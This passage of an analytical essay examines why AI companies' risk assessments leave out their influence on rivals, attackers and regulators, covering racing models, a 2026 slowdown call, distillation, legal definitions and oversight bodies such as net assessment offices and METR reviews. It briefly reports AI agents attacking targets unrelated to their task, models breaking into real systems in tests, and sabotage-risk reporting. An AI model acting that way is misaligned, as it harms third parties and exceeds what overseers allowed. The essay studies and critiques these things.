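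Gan's labs choose a speed once and keep it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capabilities and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, a single measure of how dangerous it is to race:

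- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slowdown.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable, but a permanent race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with λ = 0.9, if the leading firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it has to race again once the rival catches up. It then earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout, so it prefers to race. Slowing down is worthwhile if the rival would also hold back after catching up. The profits and the danger are the same in both cases, so an assessor who knew both exactly still couldn't predict the response without knowing what each firm expects the other to do.

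Firms also find restraint harder to sustain when they can hide their progress. Suppose a rival cannot see a new model until six months after it exists. At g = 0.5, a firm that secretly races for those six months builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the rival can react. When λ is in the middle range, this delay can be enough to make cooperation collapse.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about profit and can't speed up safety research themselves. If a company also cares about the public, or shares its safety research with rivals, restraint may be easier than it is in their model.

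### The September call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses over the next nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m., OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work.

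All three referred to Amodei or his essay, so the essay clearly prompted these statements, but it is much less clear that it changed anyone's plans. Altman had told Fortune the day before that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter about pacing in July. Members of Congress were demanding action, and Amodei's reasons included an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Rival leaders knew all this and might soon have called for a slowdown without him.

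They also had reasons to support the idea whether or not they meant to slow down. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and argues against letting the industry police itself.

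The companies' later actions are better evidence than their statements that day. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on speed. In November, Anthropic announced two measures of its own, the 14-day wait and the delay in training described earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that these more detailed proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. Amodei's rivals seem to have been more willing to endorse the general idea than his specific plan.

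The November announcement also provides a little evidence on the common argument that if one company slows down alone, investors will move their money to less careful ones. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. This doesn't fit well with the fear that even a short delay will drive investors away, but one morning's price isn't conclusive. Investors may have been reacting to something else or expected the delay to be harmless.

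### Attackers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says that in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

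Neither fact shows whether the restricted release worked. Attacks might have risen sooner or more sharply if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Open models with Mythos-level ability probably didn't start the rise, because Epoch AI's estimate of the cybersecurity lag implies they would not have arrived until October or November. The British agency also described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, so attackers may not have needed the newest abilities.

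The two kinds of access also belong to different parts of a risk assessment. Misuse of resold access to Claude is a direct risk for Anthropic, while misuse of an open model that another company distilled from Claude is an induced one. If Anthropic's work didn't contribute to the open model, an attack that uses it may be unrelated to Anthropic's decisions. According to Anthropic's February post, one network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so the market in resold access can be large. But the post concerns companies that copied Claude, and it doesn't show that attackers used the same resellers.

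To link the rise to one lab's decision, investigators would need to know which models the attackers used, how those models were built, and what the attackers would have done without them. Suppose investigators can identify the model used in each of 100 additional attacks, and 30 involved an open model whose developer had distilled a particular lab's system. If the attackers could have carried out 20 of those 30 with another model, the lab's influence accounts for the other 10. Investigators could then ask which of the lab's decisions made the distillation possible, because better account checks might have prevented it without any change to the release.

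Investigators can recover some of this evidence from seized computers and from developers' records of accounts. The last figure is the hardest to obtain, because it depends on what attackers would have done. That figure may be close to zero if equally capable open models are easy to find.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Researchers can compare how much rivals' release schedules change around an announcement with how much schedules change at companies that had less reason to react. Suppose a lab announces a major model, and its direct competitors then release new models every 90 days instead of every 120, while companies in a different part of the market go from every 120 days to every 110. The time between releases fell by 30 days for the competitors and 10 days for the other companies, so the announcement may account for the 20-day difference.

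This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The assumption fails if the direct competitors were already planning to speed up, or if better chips helped them more. A competitor can respond by starting a training run that produces nothing visible for months, so researchers who look only at the next few weeks will miss that response. The method works best when the response is quick and specific, as MiniMax's was.

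Tracing copied outputs can provide firmer evidence because it shows how one laboratory's work reached another, as well as when. Anthropic knows which abilities each laboratory tried to copy. MiniMax focused on coding and tool use, while Moonshot also targeted computer vision. If MiniMax's next model improved much more in coding and tool use than in other areas, copying would be a plausible cause. However, MiniMax presumably copied the abilities it most wanted to improve, and may also have worked hardest on those abilities in other ways.

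Anthropic's new defenses offer a better test because they seem to have sharply cut the data that distillers harvest. If copying had been saving those laboratories a lot of time, they should now fall further behind than similar developers that never relied on it. If the gap doesn't change over the next year or so, either copying mattered less than Anthropic believes or the laboratories found another source. Anthropic could publish in advance how much it expects the gap to grow, so that an awkward result would be harder to explain away.

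Where no such data exist, an assessor can ask experts in a structured way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds in late 2025. Participants gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw each other's responses, and could then revise their own. On average, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent interval 12.0 to 21.6) that competition between AI developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to between 5 and 10 percent if organizations adopted practical precautions.

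Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarize the panel's beliefs, not measured frequencies. The interval covers only the uncertainty in the panel's average, and the true risk could easily be outside it. The question also covered the whole industry, so the answer doesn't show how much any one lab contributes.

A company could adapt the method by asking a panel of experts when its closest competitor will release its next major model if the company releases its own in March, and when if the company waits until June. The difference between the two forecasts estimates Δbᵢ. The company can check only the forecast whose condition comes true, but experts who do well on those forecasts over several releases would deserve more trust on the ones it can't check.

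### Deciding with a range

These methods will usually produce a wide range, but even that can be enough to settle some decisions. Amodei argues that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, because a longer slowdown would let unrestrained projects pull ahead. Estimates of that lead vary with the model, the date and the tests. Raschka put Kimi about three months behind in December, and the US government put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in May.

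A slowdown may also shrink the American lead by less time than the slowdown lasts, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from. If this delays them by up to half the length of the slowdown, a four-month slowdown would shrink the lead by two to four months.

| Length of slowdown | Lead lost | Within a lead of 3 to 8 months? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 0.75 to 1.5 months | Yes, anywhere in the range |
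| 4 months | 2 to 4 months | Depends on both estimates |
| 12 months | 6 to 12 months | Depends on both estimates |
| 18 months | 9 to 18 months | No, anywhere in the range |

By Amodei's standard, US companies could agree to a six-week slowdown and reject an 18-month one without learning anything more about their rivals. If these ranges are roughly right, it would be a mistake to refuse the six-week slowdown because nobody can measure how China would respond. Better estimates would be worth getting for a slowdown of four months or a year.

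Repeated delays need more care than a single one. One 90-day wait would set a company back by at most about three months, which just fits within the smallest estimate of the lead. Two waits in a year could set it back six months, so the company would need to know whether its lead is closer to three months or eight. It could begin the first wait while it finds out.

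## Competing explanations for the omission

The critics' case against AI risk assessments combines a claim about what is missing with a claim about why. It has four premises:

1. An organization's influence on competitors, attackers and governments makes a material difference to risk.
2. That difference bears on the decision the assessment informs.
3. Assessments leave it out, or mention it without giving it any weight.
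4. They do so because a finding of harmful influence would hurt the organization.

The first three premises are enough to show that an assessment is incomplete. The fourth adds that it is biased, which is much harder to show because an organization could omit the same material for several innocent reasons.

### Objections to the first three premises

A skeptic could argue that an organization's influence is immaterial because, in a crowded field, a competitor would soon have done the same thing anyway. Anthropic can't easily make this argument, because its own strategy depends on influencing rivals. A better objection is that the effect may be too small to matter. MiniMax's rush to copy a new Claude model shows that releases change what rivals do, but nobody has shown how many months MiniMax gained, so a material effect on risk is plausible but unmeasured.

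A company choosing between two filters for the same release can ignore its influence on rivals if they would respond identically to both. But that influence matters when a company concludes that its activities as a whole do more good than harm, as Anthropic has done twice. An estimate of induced risk would be relevant to that conclusion even if, as a skeptic might argue, no estimate would ever change it because the company would carry on regardless. In that case, the problem would be with the company's decision.

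Anthropic and OpenAI do not omit induced risk entirely, but none of the company documents compared earlier rates it, and it does not change the overall verdict in any of them. This finding covers only what companies publish, and they may have made estimates in private.

### Five explanations

The explanations can be combined, and different ones may apply to different organizations. Each predicts something that outsiders can at least partly check.

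| Explanation | Why the assessor leaves out induced risk | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Laws and policies cover the developer's own model | Helpful influence is missing too |
| Difficulty | The effects are hard to measure and may go either way | Other questions that are equally hard get equally little space |
| Law and secrecy | Details could create liability or help rivals | General warnings without names or numbers; a fuller private version |
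| Division of labor | Another body should assess the whole field | Another body does so, using the company's data |
| Interest | A bad finding would count against the company's strategy | Companies discuss harmful influence mainly where doing so helps them |

### Scope

A company has good reasons to limit a risk assessment to its own models. It can test and repair them, and outsiders can check such an assessment more easily than one of the whole industry. If the law sets the same limit, staff who stay within it are doing what legislators asked.

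The limit in California's SB 53 is less clear than it first appears. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to" either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

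Under this definition, the developer's conduct only has to contribute to the harm. Suppose a rival distills a company's model and somebody uses the copy to make a weapon that kills people. A lawyer could argue that the company's release materially contributed to the deaths, provided the company could have foreseen the copying. The argument would be much weaker if the company had only attracted investors to the field. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) paraphrases the definition more narrowly, as a risk that the model itself will contribute to the harm, and many companies may read it the same way.

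New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the definition's exclusions, which include lawful activity by the federal government and harm to which the developer's model did not materially contribute. The list doesn't specifically exclude harm that comes through a competitor. In the findings published by the New York State Senate, legislators write that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This is true, but a developer can take great care with its own model and still speed up a careless rival.

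The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using them. It defines these risks as specific to the models' high-impact capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories commit to identifying the systemic risks that stem from the model they are assessing. A developer's influence on its competitors, such as causing a rival to shorten its schedule, is hard to fit into that commitment.

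None of these laws forbids an assessment of induced risk, but none clearly requires one, so a company that writes a framework to satisfy regulators might leave the subject out. That doesn't explain the choices in Anthropic's risk reports. The company spends about four pages there on benefits, including its good influence on others, though the laws don't require that discussion either.

Anthropic also has a legal duty that isn't limited to its models. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests, its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Those affected could include people harmed by a rival's model that Anthropic had helped to bring about. The duty doesn't dictate the contents of a risk report,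 but it makes a narrow scope harder to defend as a legal requirement.

The companies also helped set the scope of the laws. Anthropic published its first framework two years before California passed SB 53, and Stelling and colleagues write that legislators now use such frameworks "as a source and point of reference". A company that cites the law to explain the omission may therefore be relying partly on its own earlier choices.

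### Difficulty

An assessor usually can't find out what a rival would have done if the company had not released a particular model. Even a correct answer might not show whether the release made the world safer. An estimate based on so little evidence could mislead readers more than an admission that the effect is unknown, especially if it appeared next to well-tested figures about the company's own model.

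The scores in Stelling and colleagues' study give this explanation some support. They combined the best practices of all twelve companies in each area. The combination scored 75 percent on risk governance, which includes oversight and audits, but only 28 percent on risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analyzing AI risk may still be in development. Since companies are weak at estimating even direct risk, it isn't surprising that they have no figure for induced risk.

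Anthropic argues at length, with named examples, that it does good through others, although those benefits depend on the same unknown. If difficulty alone explained the gap, companies would also say little about these benefits.

Anthropic could reply that the benefits of its influence are easier to attribute to the company than any acceleration is. When a rival adopts a published safety method, the method can be traced to the company that invented it. But a rival that speeds up may be responding to several companies, cheaper chips and its own investors, and the result may be good or bad. This reply has some force because it explains why the examples of helpful influence are more concrete, and why a careful author might be more confident about them.

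This explanation doesn't work for distillation. Anthropic has counted the exchanges, named the laboratories and identified the abilities they wanted, so this harm is at least as specific to Anthropic as the spread of its training methods. Some of the benefits are also shared. Many people supported SB 53, yet Anthropic lists its own support as a benefit without estimating how much difference it made. Uncertainty about whether acceleration is good or bad also can't explain why Anthropic left the caveat out of its executive summary, where it would have taken one sentence.

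How Anthropic handles hard questions about its own models provides another test. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that one threshold in its policy concerns AI that doubles the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. To judge whether a model has crossed it, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the model's help, which nobody can observe either. Anthropic had already faced a similar difficulty under its previous policy, which had a threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In early February, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

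The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic can question its own researchers and study its own records, but can't do the same at DeepSeek. This difference justifies a wider range for induced risk, but it doesn't explain why one difficult question led to an additional report and the other to a caveat.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, notes that Amodei has also put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. That is a personal opinion, and a company should demand more evidence for a formal report. But a person who can give a range for that could also give one for how many months a release speeds up a competitor, which is far less speculative.

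### Law and secrecy

Antitrust law forbids some agreements between competitors, including those to limit output or divide a market. If an AI company published a forecast that its rivals would slow down if it did, regulators might suspect an invitation to slow down together. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case can deter cooperation on safety even if the fear has no good legal basis. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of coordination the law allows.

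Felstead writes about cooperation between companies, such as joint testing or an agreed pause. A company that uses public information to estimate its own effect on rivals isn't agreeing to anything with them, so the legal risk should be much smaller. Antitrust fears also didn't stop Amodei from publicly calling for a slowdown in September, or three rival leaders from endorsing it. A page of analysis in a risk report seems less likely to alarm regulators than those public statements.

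Liability is a more serious concern. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A company might therefore avoid promising an estimate that it isn't sure it can produce. The fine is tiny for the largest developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Lawsuits after a disaster could cost far more. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A written estimate that a release would speed up a dangerous rival could help victims show that the company foresaw the harm.

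Protecting trade secrets is another reason for companies to publish little. If a company published an analysis of which channels help rivals most, those rivals would know where to look. Anthropic cut parts of METR's findings on Anthropic's research, which shows that the company takes this danger seriously.

The legal and commercial explanations together predict quite well what Anthropic published, a general admission in the section on acceleration that gives no names or numbers. They also predict a fuller private version, but outsiders can't check whether one exists. They don't explain why the executive summary omits the admission, since Anthropic published it on page 86.

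### Securities filings and policy advocacy

If legal caution keeps companies quiet, it should be most visible in a securities filing, where investors can sue over misleading statements. But the law also gives companies a reason to disclose risks there, because investors who were warned have a weaker case. Anthropic's prospectus is unusually frank. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that its risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when Meta went public. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and discloses that four of its models broke into real systems during tests. Legal caution evidently doesn't stop the company from describing grave dangers it can't quantify.

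Much of what Anthropic's filing says about competition concerns the company's own position. According to Mills, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may advance faster than safety measures. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic plans to have AI improve its own successors and expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Mills doesn't describe any warning that Anthropic might cause harm by speeding up other developers.

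That is only weak evidence of reluctance. A news article can't cover every warning in more than 90 pages, and the section is meant to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares. If a rival's model harmed the public, Anthropic's shareholders might lose nothing, and could even gain if customers moved to a safer product. Distillation, by contrast, belongs in a prospectus as a commercial risk regardless of its effect on safety, because Anthropic can lose both customers and its technical lead through copying.

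OpenAI's IPO filing can't yet provide a comparison because the company submitted it confidentially (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) and later decided not to go public in 2026 (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026).

Companies discuss competitive effects much more freely when they want something from governments. Anthropic's most specific account of how American models help Chinese laboratories appeared in a post where it also defended export controls. In an essay where he called for laws that would bind every developer, Amodei admitted that being ahead accelerates the field. Meta described how open models would influence competition when it defended releasing them. Each claim about other developers supported the policy the company favored.

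This pattern fits the interest explanation, but it also has a more innocent reading. Someone arguing for a law has to explain what it would change, while someone writing a risk report may feel bound to include only what the evidence supports. Different teams may also write the two kinds of document. And Amodei's admission was useful to his argument but also awkward for a company that tries to stay in the lead.

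### Division of labor

Some effects are invisible to any single company. Suppose two companies release similar models in the same week, and a third responds by launching three months early. Either release alone would have prompted this, so each of the first two companies can correctly report that its own release made no difference. Their two estimates add up to zero months, but if neither had released its model, the third company would have launched three months later. Only an assessor who looks at the whole field will find this combined effect. Such an assessor could also see confidential plans that companies can't safely show one another.

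This is a strong argument about who should assess the field, but nobody seems to be making that assessment. CAISI, METR and the *International AI Safety Report* all address related subjects, but none has published an estimate of how much one company's releases speed up the others. New York is creating an office to oversee its law, but the law uses the same definition of risk as California's, so the office may not take on this work either. OpenAI's public policy agenda calls for global standards (OpenAI, 2026). Officials who set such standards would need to know how companies affect one another, and much of that information would have to come from the companies.

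Anthropic doesn't use this explanation for itself. It wrote in February that it would continue to assess acceleration, which implies that it considers the work at least partly its responsibility.

### Interest

A company can often address a dangerous ability in its own model by adding a filter, improving security or delaying release for a few weeks, and still sell the model. But if the danger comes from the company's position at the frontier, it may have to release less, spend less or give up its lead. A finding of harmful influence would therefore count against the whole strategy, and the people who approve the report are also responsible for that strategy. They can affect the result without lying if managers assign many people to study biological weapons and nobody to study rivals, because the company can then truthfully report that it knows little about rivals.

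Few companies have internal checks that would counter commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a position similar to that of a dedicated executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. In other high-risk industries, such checks help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

The best evidence that self-interest explains the omission is that Anthropic treats benefits and harms differently and is franker in its policy advocacy. But self-interest alone would not lead a company to write about acceleration at all, and Anthropic expanded its discussion in August. Admitting a vague danger might make the company look honest and do it little harm, but if both silence and disclosure count as evidence of self-interest, no evidence could count against the explanation. A more precise version would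 predict that companies disclose harmful influence only up to the point where it would require them to change a decision. Anthropic's reports fit that version so far, although an author who honestly didn't know the size of the effect might also leave the verdict unchanged.

Self-interest also can't easily explain the differences between organizations. xAI and Anthropic both have commercial reasons to avoid a bad finding, but xAI's framework doesn't mention the subject, while Anthropic wrote a section on it. The UK AI Security Institute sells no models and has little influence on foreign developers, yet its trends report doesn't cover the effects of British policy either. The report's scope is a simpler explanation in that case.

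The behavior of the two leading companies in June 2026 is equally hard to interpret. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within two weeks both published papers calling for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public. They might have done this cynically, to look responsible while they raced, or sincerely, because they believed that slowing down alone would only help their rivals.

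### Which explanations the evidence separates

The published record counts against scope and division of labor as explanations for the omission in Anthropic's reports, because the company chose a wide scope and accepted part of the work. It also shows that difficulty can't be the only reason. It doesn't show whether the numbers are missing because of self-interest, legal caution, or a sincere belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. Executives who hold that belief would naturally find the evidence that the company's influence is good more convincing.

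How far the contrast between benefits and harms should move a reader depends on Anthropic's possible reply that the benefits are easier to trace. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that interest and difficulty are equally likely to be the main reason. The reader expects to see this contrast 80 percent of the time if interest is the reason, and 20 percent of the time if difficulty is. Having seen it, the reader should put the chance of interest at:

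80/(80 + 20) = 80%

If the reader accepts that difficulty would produce the contrast half the time, because benefits really are easier to trace, the chance falls to:

80/(80 + 50) ≈ 62%

These figures are only illustrative, and the two explanations can both be true. But someone who finds the reply persuasive should be much less confident about the motive.

An outside reviewer with access to a company's staff and internal documents could learn more about why its risk assessment omits the company's own influence. If the reviewer found an unpublished estimate of that influence, secrecy would be the likely reason. If nobody had made an estimate, and the reviewer produced a usable range in a few weeks, difficulty would seem a poor explanation. If company lawyers had deleted a paragraph on the subject, the reviewer could ask what consequences they feared from publishing it.

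### Motive and effect

The reason for an omission doesn't show how much it matters. Suppose one company leaves out induced risk because of legal advice given in good faith, and the true figure is 5 in 10,000. Another leaves it out to protect its product, and the true figure is zero. The second company behaved worse, but the first company's omission leaves readers with a less accurate picture of the risk. Neither critics who prove a selfish motive nor a company that proves its good faith has shown how large the missing risk is.

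The motive matters more for deciding what to change. Legislators could fix a problem of scope by widening a definition, and a confidential channel to regulators might be enough if companies are worried about lawsuits or rivals. Neither would help much if managers don't want to know the answer, because they could satisfy a wider definition with another paragraph saying the effect is hard to analyze.

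## Institutional remedies and their record

If managers don't want an estimate of induced risk, someone else has to be able to ask for one, or a rule has to make the estimate hard to leave out. Governments have tried both approaches, with mixed results.

### Net assessment

In net assessment, analysts study both sides of a rivalry together, including how each reacts to the other. President Richard Nixon created the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1973. At the time, intelligence agencies studied foreign forces and the military studied its own, but few people had the job of combining the two analyses. Andrew Marshall ran the office until January 2015.

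Some of its Cold War work suggested that the Soviet economy was in much worse shape than the American one, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Department of Defense Needs to Relearn the (Almost) Lost Art* (2020). That made Soviet reactions to American programs more interesting, because each one cost Moscow more than it could easily afford. Marshall favored new American bombers partly because he expected Soviet leaders to respond by spending heavily on air defenses along a very long border, leaving less for offensive weapons. An analyst who considered only what the bombers could destroy would have missed this effect.

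Outsiders can't judge the record of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment well because most of its reports are secret. CNAS (2025) credits it with anticipating China's military challenge several decades early, but does so in a defense of the office after its closure, and nobody has published a list of its wrong forecasts. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office had kept poor records of one well-paid contractor's work, and Senator Charles Grassley complained that it spent money on research that had little to do with net assessment.

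On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment closed, its employees reassigned and its contracts canceled (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). His spokesman said the department would develop a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's strategic priorities, according to The Independent. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (Yang, 2025) warned that the closure would shift attention to short-term priorities and make miscalculation with China more likely. The office's staff now know that a defense secretary can close it with a memo, although Hegseth restored it that October with a smaller budget.

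A legal mandate offers only limited protection. Congress requires the Pentagon to have an office that oversees tests of major weapons, but Hegseth cut its staff in May 2025 to save a claimed $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). An oversight office can also go largely unstaffed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026.

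An AI company could copy the Pentagon's office cheaply. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in more than $20 million every three hours on average. The team would need access to the company's release plans, and its head should report to the board, since the chief executive is responsible for the strategy the team would examine. The company could also set a minimum budget and staff in its charter, so that managers couldn't quietly shrink the team after an unwelcome finding.

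### Rival teams

In 1976, the CIA let outsiders challenge its estimate of Soviet strategic forces using the same secret evidence. Critics, including members of the president's intelligence advisory board, thought the agency had been too optimistic. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, approved outside panels on missile accuracy, low-altitude air defense and Soviet strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as Team B, and the agency's analysts were Team A.

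Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and took seriously the idea of fighting and winning a nuclear war. It accused the analysts of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It also largely rejected the view that fear of the United States explained the Soviet buildup. If Team B was right about that, Δbᵢ was small, because American restraint would have done little to slow the buildup.

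Many of Team B's specific claims were wrong, though supporters still credit the exercise with exposing untested assumptions. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might exist and be well hidden. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernizing its forces, so Team B had pushed analysts further in the wrong direction.

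The choice of members caused much of the trouble. In 1978, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the panel on objectives for representing only one side of the debate. Its members were also far more senior than many of the analysts they faced. The press reported their conclusions within weeks. The two technical panels were much less controversial, probably because their questions were narrower.

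Before a major release, an AI company could give two teams the same internal evidence and ask one to argue that competitors would barely react and the other that they would speed up. The board should choose both teams, since managers might pick weak opponents. The question should be narrow, such as how much earlier the closest competitor will launch. In the earlier example, a rival's model added 6 in 10,000 to the risk each year, so if the teams answered half a month and three months, the induced risk would be between 0.25 and 1.5 in 10,000. The direct risk was 1 in 10,000, so the company would learn that the disagreement is large enough to matter.

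### Analytic standards and an ombudsman

After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required common standards for intelligence analysis. The agencies' directive lists nine, including that analysts must explain how uncertain they are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and point out when a judgment has changed. It also assigns probability ranges to common phrases, so that "unlikely" means a chance of 20 to 45 percent.

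These nine rules make an assessment easier to check, but analysts can follow them all without ever asking how a foreign government is reacting to American policy. To get that question answered, an agency or company would have to add a tenth rule requiring analysts to state how their own side's actions affect each main judgment.

Analysts can report pressure to an ombudsman. The CIA appointed one in 1992, after the fight over Gates's nomination, and the 2004 law led to a similar post in the office of the director of national intelligence. Before the Iraq war, the CIA's ombudsman heard complaints about repeated questioning from officials but had no power to stop it. He later told the Senate that the questioning was harsher than anything he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

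In the best-documented case, the intelligence director's ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported to the Senate in January 2021 on analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that officials had delayed or distorted some of the work on Russia. He also found that some analysts who studied China had been reluctant to put their findings forward because they didn't want to support administration policies they disagreed with. An ombudsman can therefore discover when analysts slant an assessment either for or against their government's policy.

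But Zulauf's report came after the election, and an ombudsman works for the same leadership as the analysts. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that the acting director removed roughly 50 career and political staff within days in June 2026. An ombudsman also depends on complaints, and if analysts consider their government's policy outside their job, none of them will complain when an assessment omits it.

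Anthropic has a partial equivalent. Its policy lets staff anonymously report possible breaches to more than one person, and the recipients must include a board member if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates. But the system covers breaches of the policy, and omitting an estimate of induced risk doesn't breach it. Anthropic could fix this by also letting staff report important omissions from risk assessments.

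### Outside review

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates producing facts, for example by testing a model, from judging whether the available evidence supports a conclusion. People often lump the two together as third-party assessment. CAISI produced facts when it tested DeepSeek, while METR mostly judges evidence when it reviews Anthropic's reports.

In October 2025, after seeing both redacted and unredacted drafts, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It warned that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear but some of the reasoning weak.

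METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this source was very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but that later evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

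Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. The main benefit of an outside reviewer is prompting such corrections, since a reader of the original would have seen a correct conclusion and had little reason to suspect that the argument for it was poor. The episode also shows a limit of outside review. The section relied on private evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers did not examine whether leaving that evidence out of the report was appropriate.

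METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went much deeper. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

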